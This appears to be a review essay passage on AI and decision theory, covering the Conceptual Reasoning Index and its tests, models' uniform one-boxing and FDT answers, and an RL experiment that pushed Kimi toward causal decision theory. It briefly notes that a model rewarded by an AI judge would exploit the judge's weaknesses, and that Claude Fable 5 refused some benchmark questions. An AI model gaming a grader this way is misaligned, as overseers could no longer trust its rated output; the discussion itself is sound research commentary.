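In *AI for Philosophy* (2026), David Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, names decision theory, formal epistemology and axiomatic metaphysics among the "most promising candidates" for philosophy driven by AI. He argues that answering one philosophical question often requires results from several other areas, and that AI agents can search all of them. Agents can also formalise large numbers of published theories and look for counterexamples. He thinks existing models are capable enough for this work because it requires neither good prose nor great originality. He acknowledges that no AI system has a well-documented record of solving a philosophical problem.

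The older work with theorem provers supports part of this. Leo-II found a contradiction that experts had missed for decades, without any of the general knowledge of a modern language model. Decision theory has many similar questions, such as whether one axiom follows from the others or whether a theory violates a principle that its own defenders accept. A program can probably calculate more in decision theory than in most other areas of philosophy.

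Formalising theories in large numbers is more doubtful. Functional decision theory, for example, still lacks a general method for drawing the diagrams of dependence it relies on, so a model that formalised the theory would have to invent one. If the model then found a counterexample, defenders of the theory could reasonably blame the invented method. Oppenheimer and Zalta took six years to publish a corrected translation of their own argument, which was only a few lines long. Reviewing thousands of machine-made formalisations of other people's theories would take much more work.

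Strohmaier is probably right that decision theory is more promising than most of philosophy, but that doesn't show that the field's central disputes will be resolved. His strongest point is that AI makes it easy to explore many formalisations. A model could produce fifty versions of FDT, with different accounts of dependence, and report which results hold in all of them. A counterexample that appeared in every version would be much harder to dismiss as a translation error, although people would first have to agree on which versions count as FDT.

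## How well models reason about decision theory and judge arguments

Decision theorists do most of their work in informal prose, which a proof assistant can't check until somebody has formalised it. To help with this work directly, a model has to understand the rival theories and recognise when an argument fails. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combined three tests of these abilities into a score from 0 to 100. They estimate that a model could score at most about 91. The best model scored 73.6 in August 2026.

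Four of the six authors work at Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety. The other two work at Anthropic, whose model Claude Opus 5 ranked first on the index. They built the index because they hope that AI will help people plan for the risks of AI, and much of this planning depends more on argument than on experiments. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) opposes this aim, arguing that current AI systems are safe in large part because they are weak at this kind of reasoning.

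The index covers "conceptual questions". *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the largest of the index's three tests, defines these as questions on which people can make progress by arguing, even though they have neither the true answer nor an accepted method for finding it. This definition includes whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem, but not whether a set of axioms is consistent.

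| Test | What the model does | Items | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | rates objections to a position | 1,461 objections | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | gives probabilities and preferences that ought to fit together | 567 constraints | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | answers multiple-choice questions on decision theory | 407 questions | 20% | 100 |

### Questions with agreed answers

Of the three tests, only DTBench deals entirely with decision theory. Its 407 capability questions concern Newcomb-like problems, in which a choice is evidence about something it does not cause, such as an earlier prediction of that choice or the choice of the agent's copy. Oesterheld, who also co-wrote the paper on extracting money from causal decision theorists, wrote the vast majority of the questions, and Cooper independently checked every answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress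 in AI, reports that guessing scores 40%, which implies that most questions offer only two or three answers.

Questions about what a particular theory recommends in Newcomb's problem have agreed answers, because the theory's critics need to know what it recommends as much as its defenders do. In one invented example, a predictor is right 60% of the time, whichever way the agent chooses. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds $4,000 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing otherwise. What does evidential decision theory recommend?

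V(one box) = 0.6 × 4,000 = 2,400

V(both boxes) = 1,000 + 0.4 × 4,000 = 2,600

Causal and evidential decision theorists would agree that the answer is both boxes. A model that had only learned to associate EDT with one-boxing would get this wrong.

Some cases have an agreed answer because the theories recommend the same choice. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the opaque box only after watching the agent choose, the choice causes the contents, so CDT and EDT both recommend leaving the $1,000. Supporters of rival theories also agree on many facts about a situation. For example, they can agree that two identical deterministic programs given the same input will produce the same output, even if they disagree about what this implies for how the programs should choose.

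(DTBench has another 130 questions about attitudes, which do not count towards the index. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes how they classify an answer as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither.)

Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly, so it missed about eight. Where it refused to answer, Cooper and colleagues used Opus 5's answer. Only a few of the correct answers could be lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + 0.4(1 − k), which equals 0.98 when k is about 0.97.

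The best models can work out what the established theories imply in small, fully specified cases, which is useful for comparing theories over thousands of cases. But this ability is far from enough to solve the open problems, since Oesterheld could presumably answer all 407 questions and is still working on those problems.

### Rating objections

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) counts for more than the other two tests combined. It relies on the idea that people can often agree about how good an argument is even when they disagree about its conclusion. Cooper and colleagues point out that few big philosophical debates have been settled, but both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and textbooks teach those arguments.

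David Lewis, for example, remained a two-boxer even though he thought his side's reply to "why ain'cha rich?" should persuade only people who already accepted CDT.

The dataset contains 560 position texts, drawn from sources such as books, blogs, students' coursework and competitive debates. Decision theory is only one of the topics, alongside ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and the risks of AI. People and language models wrote the 1,461 objections. Human experts then rated each objection from 0 to 1 in seven ways:

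| Rating | What the expert estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | how far the objection refutes those claims |
| Correctness | how much of what the objection asserts is true |
| Clarity | how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | how much of it contributes nothing |
| Single issue | whether it keeps to one point |
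| Overall | how good it is, all things considered |

Centrality and strength have a fairly exact meaning. If a reader finds the position entirely convincing, an objection with centrality c and strength s should reduce her confidence in it from 1 to 1 − cs.

The same rule applies to arguments with uncertain premises. The rubric, the written guide for the raters, gives an example in which X and Y are independent, each is 50% likely, and either would establish Z. Z is then 75% likely. Refuting X would reduce this to 50%, a fall of one third, so an objection to X has a centrality of 1/3. Suppose the objection only makes X half as likely, which is a strength of 1/2. Multiplying centrality by strength gives 1/6, so the probability of Z should fall by a sixth, to 62.5%. Calculating it directly, with X at 25%, gives the same result.

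To reach the overall rating, the rater starts from this product and adjusts it for insight, clarity and errors. A perfect refutation might get only 0.5 if the objection is full of mistakes and padding.

Several rules stop objections from getting credit too easily. Appeals to authority get no credit, so pointing out that more philosophers favour taking both boxes would not count as an objection to one-boxing. Nor does a point get credit if anyone who held the position would obviously know it already. If a position has two equally plausible readings, an objection that refutes only one of them should get a very low rating.

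One of the published examples is an argument that a moral conclusion can follow from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie has a moral duty to marry her.

One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection is weak because the premise only reports what somebody believes, and one can accept the report without thinking that Bertie ought to do anything. Three experts rated it 0, 0 and 0.05 overall. A better objection is that the second premise is implicitly a moral claim, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same experts rated this objection 0.95, 1 and 1. They could agree about what is wrong with this argument without agreeing about whether any moral conclusion follows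 from facts.

Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated the bad objection 0.9. It reasoned that the first premise "smuggles in normative content", although it had noted that the premise describes a belief. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical case of a model reaching a wrong conclusion without much thought.

### From ratings to a score

The index uses only the overall ratings. Epoch AI explains that the LMCA score is the Pearson correlation between the model's ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. If the model rates objection i at xᵢ, the experts' average is yᵢ, and x̄ and ȳ are the means over all the objections, the correlation is

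r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

The correlation between the two sets of ratings is 1 if they rise together in a straight line and around 0 if the model rates at random.

A model's ratings can have a correlation of 1 with experts' ratings without matching them. Suppose the experts rate three objections 0, 0.2 and 1, and a model rates them 0.5, 0.6 and 1. The model rates the weak objections much too high, but r is 1 because each of its ratings is 0.5 plus half the experts' rating. This doesn't matter for picking out the best objections, but it does for deciding whether a particular objection is good enough to make someone abandon a position.

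The correlation also pools objections to different positions, so a model can score higher by recognising kinds of objection that tend to be weak. Cooper and colleagues describe a version of the dataset with 951 objections. Models wrote about half of these, and their objections were disproportionately weak, while the long objections that the researchers wrote themselves, in a distinctive style, were almost always strong. The researchers suspect that a judge could do well by learning to tell the styles apart.

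At least one model has the opposite bias. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* examined 100 objections that the experts had rated at 0.1 or below. Qwen 3.6-27B, a comparatively small model, gave 0.9 or more to 29% of those written by models and 10% of those written by people. It may have overrated objections because they were fluent. But LMCA's builders had deliberately included objections that earlier AI judges overrated or disagreed about, so a model was likely to overrate some of these. Rewording the objections barely changed Qwen's ratings, so the ratings did not depend on the exact wording, though they may have depended on other superficial features that survive rewording.

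An alternative measure avoids some of these problems by comparing only objections to the same position. If the expert rates two objections 0.45 and 0.43 and the model puts them in the wrong order, its loss is the difference, 0.02. If the model rates them equally, its loss is half that. In 2025, random ratings had an average loss of 0.173, and the best model, GPT-5, had 0.080. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8 in a small evaluation, which suggests further progress, although the objections were not the same.

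Long reasoning did little to help the 2025 models. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's loss slightly, from 0.090 to 0.086, but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guessed that models mostly learn to reason at length on mathematics and programming, and that this skill does not carry over to philosophy. Reasoning helped Opus 4.8 more, lowering its loss from 0.065 to 0.050, so the guess may no longer hold for newer models.

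### Whose ratings are they?

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 objections. The experts produced 2,140 ratings, so at most 679 objections have more than one. At least 782, over half, have a single rating, which is nearly always Cooper's. LMCA might therefore measure how well a model can imitate Cooper's judgment.

The researchers' answer is that other experts largely agree with her. To measure the distance between two people's ratings of an objection, they use the formula

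0.5|Δ overall| + 0.2|Δ(centrality × strength)| + 0.1|Δ clarity| + 0.1|Δ correctness| + 0.05|Δ dead weight| + 0.05|Δ single issue|

where Δ is the difference between the two ratings. (If the reference rater puts clarity below 0.5, only clarity and the overall rating count, with equal weight.) For the bad objection about Aunt Dahlia, Opus 4 matched Cooper on centrality, clarity, dead weight and single issue. But it gave 0.9 where she gave 0 for both strength and overall quality, and 1 where she gave 0 for correctness. The distance is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73, one of the model's largest errors.

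The formula multiplies centrality by strength because experts often divide the credit for an objection differently between the two. One position text supports approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, partly on the grounds that it lets them vote honestly without thinking about strategy. One objection is that a voter who likes two candidates almost equally should vote for only one of them if the other is the main rival. Cooper gave this objection a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, and another rater gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave the objection 0.35 overall.

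Oesterheld and Cooper both rated the same 209 objections in 2025. His ratings differed from her first ratings by an average of 0.139, while GPT-5's differed from hers by an average of 0.208. The two experts therefore agreed with each other considerably more than GPT-5, the best model at the time, agreed with Cooper, though they were far from full agreement.

The researchers also ran a more thorough check on 52 objections to 19 positions. Four experts rated all of them and two others rated some. The experts then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours in meetings, and further in writing. They were to change a rating only in response to a specific consideration, never just because the others disagreed. Each expert's first ratings differed from the final group average by between 0.081 and 0.127 on average, and their final ratings by between 0.058 and 0.069. GPT-5's ratings differed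 from it by 0.169 on average. This comparison slightly favours the humans, because each expert's own final ratings are part of the group average.

Many of the large disagreements arose because people read the texts differently, and discussion resolved most of them. The experts even came to agree closely on the strength of one objection, although some accepted its conclusion and others rejected it. The approach needs this kind of agreement to work for Newcomb's problem.

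Three large disagreements remained. One was about an objection to the argument that poverty does not make people less free because only interference by others can do that. The objection is that someone born without legs and someone whose government removed their legs at birth live under the same constraint, so it seems odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Cooper rated this objection 0.35 overall, while the other three experts gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. If Cooper had been the only rater, as she was for many objections, a model that gave the four experts' average of 0.63 would have seemed to rate it much too highly.

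The experts disagreed here about how intuitive the comparison was. Many arguments in decision theory depend on such comparisons, including Nozick's case of the son choosing a career. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that an objection is sometimes little more than disagreement with a contested view such as one-boxing, and that raters then have to take a side. They found that this caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation did, but accept that other raters might have produced different results.

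Most of the experts helped build the dataset, so they may share assumptions that an outsider would question. It would be more convincing if a committed causal theorist, an evidential theorist and a defender of FDT independently rated the same objections about Newcomb's problem and agreed. LMCA's results make such agreement more likely than the state of the debate might suggest, but they don't demonstrate it.

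Disagreement between experts is also why the estimated ceiling is 85, a correlation of 0.85. Even a perfect judge of arguments would not match imperfect human ratings exactly. The simplest assumption is that each rating is the objection's real quality plus unrelated random error. A perfect judge's correlation with the ratings would then be the square root of the share of their variation that comes from quality. On this assumption, a ceiling of 0.85 means that quality accounts for 0.85² ≈ 72% of the variation in the ratings, and error for the other 28%.

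This calculation allows for the experts' random mistakes but not for mistakes they share. If all the experts undervalue some kind of argument, a model that values it correctly will lose points. A model that learned the experts' personal habits could also score above 85 without judging arguments any better. LMCA can distinguish poor judges from good ones, but it becomes less informative as models approach the level of the people who made it.

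### Consistent answers

ACCoRD does not need any expert to rate an answer. It asks separate instances of a model for probabilities or preferences and checks whether the replies fit together. The simplest constraint is

P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

because A is true whenever A and B are both true. Let A be "taking both boxes is rational in Newcomb's problem" and B be "defecting is rational against an exact copy". If one instance of a model puts A at 0.4 and another puts "A and B" at 0.5, at least one of them has made a mistake. We can know this without knowing anything about who is right about Newcomb's problem.

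Models generated nearly 14,000 such constraints of 18 types, and an automated process filtered them. Cooper and colleagues then checked and approved 567 by hand, and only these count towards the index.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. A causal theorist might put A at 0.95 and "A and B" at 0.94, and an evidential theorist might put them at 0.05 and 0.04. Both satisfy the constraint, but they can't both be right to be so confident. A model could also satisfy it by answering 0.5 to everything. Those answers would violate the rule that the probabilities of three mutually exclusive possibilities add up to at most 1, so testing several kinds of constraint makes it harder to pass without reasoning. But a model could still pass every consistency test by consistently applying a mistaken theory.

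Cooper and colleagues make only a modest claim for ACCoRD, which is that if a model is inconsistent on a set of questions, that is a good sign that one cannot, by default, trust its reasoning about them. This is reasonable, and it matters in practice because a researcher who asks a model whether an argument for FDT works should get much the same answer if she asks again tomorrow or splits the question into parts.

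### The combined score

On the index, 0 corresponds to random guessing. With the estimated ceilings, the highest score a model could be expected to reach is

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Opus 5 scored 73.6 ± 2.1, about 17 points short. The best models have nearly reached the maximum on DTBench, but the highest scores on LMCA and ACCoRD were still well below their ceilings. Strong models therefore lose points mainly because they misjudge arguments and are inconsistent, and hardly at all because they lack knowledge of decision theory.

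Two models can get the same total score with different strengths. Suppose both score 97 on DTBench. If the first gets 70 on LMCA and 61 on ACCoRD, its total is 73.6. If the second gets 60 on LMCA and 91 on ACCoRD, its total is also 73.6, although it is worse at judging arguments. A model that couldn't judge arguments at all could still score 40 if it did perfectly on the other two tests. Anyone choosing a model to help with philosophy should therefore look at the separate scores.

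Limits on response length can also affect results. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which used 747 of LMCA's objections to evaluate other models, first limited each response to 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Most of Qwen3.8-27B's responses reached the limit before the model finished reasoning, so the researchers repeated the test on a smaller set with four times the limit. The index avoids this problem by running every model at its maximum token limit and effort.

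Fable 5 did better than Opus 5 on many other benchmarks but worse on the index. In the 2025 LMCA results, however, newer and larger models usually rated objections better, so the skill seems related to general ability but not identical to it.

The index's scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues saw no sign of a slowdown and loosely estimated that LMCA would begin to saturate in about a year. The figure of 73.6 is for models available on 10 August, so the best models in December probably do better.

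### Writing objections

The index gives a model credit for recognising a strong objection, but not for inventing one, which is a different skill. Oesterheld and Conitzer's case of the seller takes only a few lines to check, but philosophers had been arguing about Newcomb's problem for half a century before anyone published this objection.

Cooper and colleagues have a method for testing how well models come up with new objections, which they hope to add to the index. For example, if a position text already has three objections with expert ratings, one model writes a fourth. A second model then rates the new objection using the rubric and the three existing objections with their ratings. They report that this produces fairly accurate ratings.

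The three examples probably help because they show the second model how the experts read that particular text, and differences in reading are a major reason the experts disagree. But the most valuable objection would be one nobody had thought of, and it might have little in common with the examples. Models also sometimes make a correct point almost by accident and then show in the next sentence that they have not understood it. The experts found such objections hard to rate.

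A judge's errors matter more when it has to select from many objections. Qwen overrated 29% of the weak objections written by models. Suppose a model writes 100 objections, of which 5 are good, and a judge with that error rate gives all 5 high ratings. It would also give high ratings to about 28 bad ones. Qwen is far from the best judge, and training on the experts' ratings made it much better, but *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* expects that a model rewarded for high ratings from such a judge would exploit its weaknesses.

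One person could check a shortlist of 33 objections in about three to eight hours, since the experts took 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short objection to a short text. To find out whether the judge had rejected any good objections, that person would also need to read some of those it had rated poorly.

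## What models say about contested questions, and what their agreement shows

Recent language models agree with each other about Newcomb's problem far more than philosophers do. In *LLMs views on philosophy 2026* (2026), several models took the PhilPapers survey five times each. The two strongest, Claude Opus 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, chose one box every time. When researchers asked newer models in August 2026 to name the correct decision theory, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in all 100 of its samples.

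Two-boxers slightly outnumber one-boxers among philosophers and greatly outnumber them among decision theorists. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73% of 48 decision theorists endorsed taking both boxes and 21% endorsed taking one. The models' answer, one-boxing, is therefore a minority view among these experts. The models may have evaluated the arguments better than the experts did, or their training may favour one-boxing whether or not it is rational.

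### Where the answers might come from

One suspected source is the forum LessWrong, where much of the work on FDT and UDT first appeared. In a 2013 survey of more than 1,000 of its users, one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing. *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing*, a discussion on the forum, points out that some models call the predictor "Omega", as LessWrong's users do but most philosophers don't. However, the models in the original test never mentioned FDT or UDT, which is surprising if they had absorbed the forum's views. When another user repeated the test, two models referred to such theories.

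The prompt can also change a model's answer. One tester found that Claude Fable took both boxes under a default prompt, but took one box when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about its own position. An answer to the default prompt may therefore partly reflect what experts think.

Epoch AI records how often each model's answers to DTBench's 130 attitude questions match what EDT recommends. The questions mainly separate CDT from its rivals. EDT and FDT give the same answer to nearly all of them, so a high match rate does not mean that a model prefers EDT to FDT.

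Some of the questions are also poor guides to which theory a model favours. A comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* gives an example. Alice is programming an AI agent, and her AI assistant notices that the agent will learn to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. Asked whether the assistant must warn her, Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But an evidential theorist could also say no, for instance because she thinks the difference won't matter for Alice's program.

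Cooper set such questions aside and found 17 others on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. She thinks EDT and FDT recommend the same thing on 13 of them, so a preference for FDT can't explain those answers. In one of the 13, which resembles the smoking gene case, Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking, although FDT and EDT with the tickle defence both recommend smoking. The model leans towards one family of theories but does not apply any theory in it consistently.

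More capable models tend to reject CDT more often. Across all the models DTBench compares, the correlation between scores on the capability questions and rejection of CDT is about 0.8. It is 0.97 for Anthropic's models and 0.55 for OpenAI's. Among Anthropic's flagship models, however, release date predicts rejection of CDT just as well as capability scores do. Newer models differ from older ones in their training as well as their ability, so opponents of CDT can't infer from the correlation alone that better reasoning leads models to reject the theory.

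DTBench also tested a less interesting explanation, that all models have the same bias towards EDT and the better ones are simply better at working out which answer EDT gives. It used groups of questions about the same scenario to control for how well each model understood that scenario. Models with greater general capability still leaned further towards EDT, which is evidence against this explanation but leaves the cause unknown.

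### Training Kimi to defect

An experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, showed that training can change a model's opinion of decision theories without giving it any new arguments about them. The researchers used reinforcement learning on 32 short scenarios, each a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of Kimi that had received the same prompt. In one, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold their price or slash it. In another, each copy writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating. The prompts never used words such as "prisoner", "defect" or "Newcomb", but Kimi reliably recognised the structure. The basic payoffs were:

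| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Kimi defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

For each prompt, Kimi produced a group of 16 answers. The grade for each answer was the average payoff it would earn against the others in its group. Suppose that the group is large and a fraction c of it cooperates. Then

grade of a cooperator = c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−1) = 2c − 1

grade of a defector = c × 2 + (1 − c) × 0 = 2c

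group average = c(2c − 1) + (1 − c)2c = c

The training made an answer more likely if its grade was above the group average and less likely if it was below. In a mixed group where a fraction c cooperates, each cooperator's grade is 1 − c below the average and each defector's is c above it. For example, if 90% of the group cooperates, cooperators are 0.1 below the average and defectors are 0.9 above it. Defection therefore becomes more common, and the average payoff falls from 0.9 towards 0, although every copy would get 1 if they all cooperated.

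This grading scheme compares one answer with another while holding the rest of the group fixed, which is how a causal theorist compares her options. It would reward defection even if EDT or FDT were correct.

Training ended after 70 steps, when Kimi's behaviour had settled. In the stallholder scenario, Kimi at first went back and forth at length, then decided to hold its price because it expected its copy to reason the same way. By the end of training, it concluded that slashing the price was better whatever the copy did.

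Kimi's opinions shifted as well. The researchers asked it 1,000 times which decision theory was correct, and it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before the training. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. If each answer had been equally likely to move in either direction, the chance of a result at least this favourable to CDT would have been about 5 in a million. Only 3 of the 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Another 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were abstract questions about the theories, and 3 were stag hunts, games in which cooperating pays only if the others cooperate too.

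After the training, Kimi still answered just under 90% of the capability questions about the theories correctly, but its new answers on contested questions were not very consistent. Asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, Kimi answered yes in 0 of 20 samples before the training and 18 of 20 afterwards. Asked whether *LessWrong* recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it answered yes in 0 of 20 both times. LessWrong's users mostly recommend cooperating, so a model that answers yes to the first question should also answer yes to the second. In its written reasoning, Kimi reasoned its way to the forum's position once the question had mentioned the forum.

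It isn't clear that Kimi learned causal decision theory as such, because other theories can also recommend defecting in these games. Kimi's answers are partly random, so its copy may choose differently. Let p be the probability that the copy cooperates given that Kimi cooperates, and q the probability that the copy cooperates given that Kimi defects. EDT recommends cooperating only if

2p − 1 > 2q

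that is, if p exceeds q by more than a half. Suppose that Kimi starts out with no idea how often it cooperates and considers every frequency equally likely. Cooperating once would then raise its estimate for the copy to 2/3, and defecting would lower it to 1/3. The difference is only a third, so EDT recommends defecting.

Some of the scenarios also raised the reward for exploiting a cooperator from 2 to 10. If two copies each cooperate with probability r, each expects 9r − 8r². This peaks at about 2.5 when r is 9/16, while constant cooperation gives each copy only 1. An FDT agent that could randomise would therefore defect nearly half the time. Training still pushed Kimi past this point to constant defection, but the early stages would not have distinguished CDT from FDT in these scenarios. Kimi may have come to favour CDT partly because so much text associates it with defecting.

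The researchers stress how artificial the experiment was. They chose an extremely simple environment and a grading method that would make the effect easy to observe. They think companies are very unlikely to train their models on games that mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma so directly. Commercial training might include far more interaction between agents, but the pressure towards CDT would probably be weaker and noisier. They have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in commercial training, and they note that further training aimed at particular attitudes might easily override it.

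Even so, the experiment is a reason to be cautious in interpreting the 100 out of 100 for FDT. A few dozen games changed a model's answers to abstract questions, even though the rewards in those games carried no information about which theory is correct. Nobody has shown that a similar process produced the preference for FDT, but the strength and stability of that preference are not evidence against this explanation.

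### Simulated philosophers

A researcher who distrusts a model's own opinion might ask it to represent other people's, for example by commenting on a draft first as a causal decision theorist and then as an evidential one. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested how well models can stand in for real philosophers. They gave seven models the education, specialisms and interests of 277 philosophers, taken from public profiles, and asked the models to answer 100 survey questions as each person.

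Shi and Haupt converted the answers to a scale from 0 for "reject" to 1 for "accept" and measured how much they varied on each question. The average variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times higher among the real philosophers (0.062) than among the simulated ones (0.026 to 0.043). On ten questions, the philosophers simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5 all gave the same answer.

Some of this loss would occur even if a model's probabilities exactly matched how philosophers divide. Shi and Haupt ran the models at "temperature 0", a setting that makes a model give its most probable answer every time. Suppose 60% of philosophers accept some view, nothing in the profiles helps to predict which ones, and the model gives "accept" a probability of 60% for each person. It will then answer "accept" every time, so all 277 simulated philosophers accept the view and the variance is zero.

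This setting can also exaggerate the differences between groups. If 55% of specialists and 45% of everyone else accept a view, the most probable answer is "accept" for every specialist and "reject" for everyone else. So the setting may account for some of the stereotyping that Shi and Haupt report. In the full PhilPapers survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason. In the models' answers, that gap averaged 69 points.

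Other errors are harder to explain in this way. Four of the models portrayed philosophers of biology as about 43 points more likely than others to think that personal identity is biological, but the full survey found no significant link. The models seem to have guessed people's opinions from the names of their fields. The comparison with the 277 real philosophers is weaker evidence, because fewer than five of them specialized in the relevant field. They also left 81% of the questions unanswered. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

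Shi and Haupt tried to improve one small model by training it on real survey answers. The links between its answers to different questions became more realistic, but it also began giving every philosopher the same answer on 15 questions.

When models are asked for their own views, their answers are similarly uniform. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes a survey in which the philosopher David Freeborn found that models often agree where philosophers don't. This was true even of models marketed as ideologically different, such as Claude and Grok. Freeborn is wary of calling the answers beliefs, because models often play a role suggested by the prompt and may change their answers under pressure in conversation.

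In work on decision theory, the danger is that a simulated opponent will be too typical. A model that simulates a causal decision theorist from that label alone could easily leave out a concession like the one David Lewis made about the "why ain'cha rich?" argument.

### What agreement is worth

Uniform answers are not in themselves a fault. Every good model gives 56 for 7 × 8, and nobody would want more variety there. According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), training reduces the variety of a model's answers partly by making them more accurate, and the loss is harmful when it narrows the range of views people encounter. On a disputed question, the value of agreement depends on how reliable the judges are and whether their errors are independent.

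Suppose that three judges each answer a yes-or-no question, that each is right 70% of the time, and that "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and all three are wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. When they agree, the probability that they are right is

0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 0.93

But if all three rely on the same source, which is right 70% of the time, they always agree, and the probability that they are right stays at 70%.

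Usually one can't be sure whether the judges share a source. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they do, and that they are otherwise independent. The probability that a unanimous answer is right then depends on the number of judges as follows:

| Judges who all agree | Certainly independent | 20% chance of a shared source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.73 |
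| 100 | almost 1 | 0.70 |

With more judges, unanimity eventually becomes less convincing. A hundred independent judges who are each right 70% of the time would almost never all agree, so if a hundred judges do agree, their answers almost certainly share a source. The 100 identical answers from Claude Fable 5 do, since they all come from one model. They show how consistently the model favours FDT, but they count as one judge, and GPT-5.6 Sol adds at most one more.

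Models from different companies are not fully independent either, because they learn from much of the same public text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 says the model's training data includes synthetic data generated by other models, which can also spread opinions.

Mixing models can still make a group's ideas more diverse in some settings. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared groups of agents running on one model with groups combining GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4. When some agents had more authority than others, mixing models increased the diversity of ideas by 34% in one arrangement and 15% in another. Mixing did not increase diversity when the agents had equal authority. These are older models, and a wider range of ideas does not guarantee that the models' errors are independent.

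The figure of 70% is a further difficulty, because nobody can measure how often a model is right about questions with no agreed answer. Fable 5's near-perfect score on DTBench's capability questions doesn't show how reliably it can tell which theory is correct. If the training text is misleading and each judge is right only 40% of the time, agreement between three independent judges makes their answer *less* likely to be right:

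0.4³ / (0.4³ + 0.6³) ≈ 0.23

A causal theorist could say this about one-boxing, and an evidential theorist could say the same about the experts who take both boxes.

Agreement between models would be more informative if it persisted under changes that shouldn't affect the answer. *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing* sets out a plan to describe Newcomb-like problems in unfamiliar language and see whether models reason the same way. If a model one-boxes only when it recognises Newcomb's problem, it is probably repeating a familiar answer. A stricter test would be to train models on text that leaves out the whole debate, then give them the cases and the arguments. If these models also converged on FDT, LessWrong could not explain their agreement, although some other feature of their training might.

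One model persuading another is limited evidence for the winning position. A commenter on *LLMs views on philosophy 2026* described a debate in which GPT-5 defended moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, and Claude Opus 4.1 argued against it but eventually conceded. GPT-5 may have had the better argument, or Opus may have yielded to a persistent opponent. Having the models swap sides could help distinguish these explanations. If Opus also conceded when defending realism, its concessions would be little evidence of which side had the better argument.

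### Philosophers are trained too

Defenders of the models can reply that human experts' opinions have the same weakness. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion said that decision theorists prefer two-boxing because they learned it as the "rational" choice. Selection could have a similar effect if students who find causal reasoning natural are more likely to specialise in decision theory. Decision theorists also read many of the same papers, so the judgments of the 35 out of 48 who favoured two-boxing are not independent.

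This is a good reason not to settle Newcomb's problem by counting experts, but it applies equally to the nine-to-one majority on LessWrong, and it doesn't make the models' agreement stronger evidence. About a fifth of decision theorists take one box despite having studied the same literature as their colleagues, so their education did not fix their answers. There is no similar evidence for the two models, which gave the same answer 200 times out of 200.

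Researchers can change what a model is trained on and see how its answers change, an experiment they can't run on philosophers. They could train one copy of a model on texts that favour causal decision theory and another on texts that favour functional decision theory, then show both the same new argument. An argument that shifted both copies' answers in the same direction would deserve a closer look, whichever theory it supported.

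## Attempts to have language models do original conceptual work

A model can answer questions about decision theory correctly and favour one theory consistently without producing a new idea. Some researchers have asked models for help with their own unsolved problems. Others have had models write whole philosophy papers, or have built systems that run many AI tasks on a single question. One has to know whether the central idea came from the model or a person to judge how original the results are.

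### Help with agent foundations

Researchers in agent foundations look for mathematical definitions of agency, reasoning and choice that apply to agents who are part of the world they reason about. The five-and-ten problem comes from this field.

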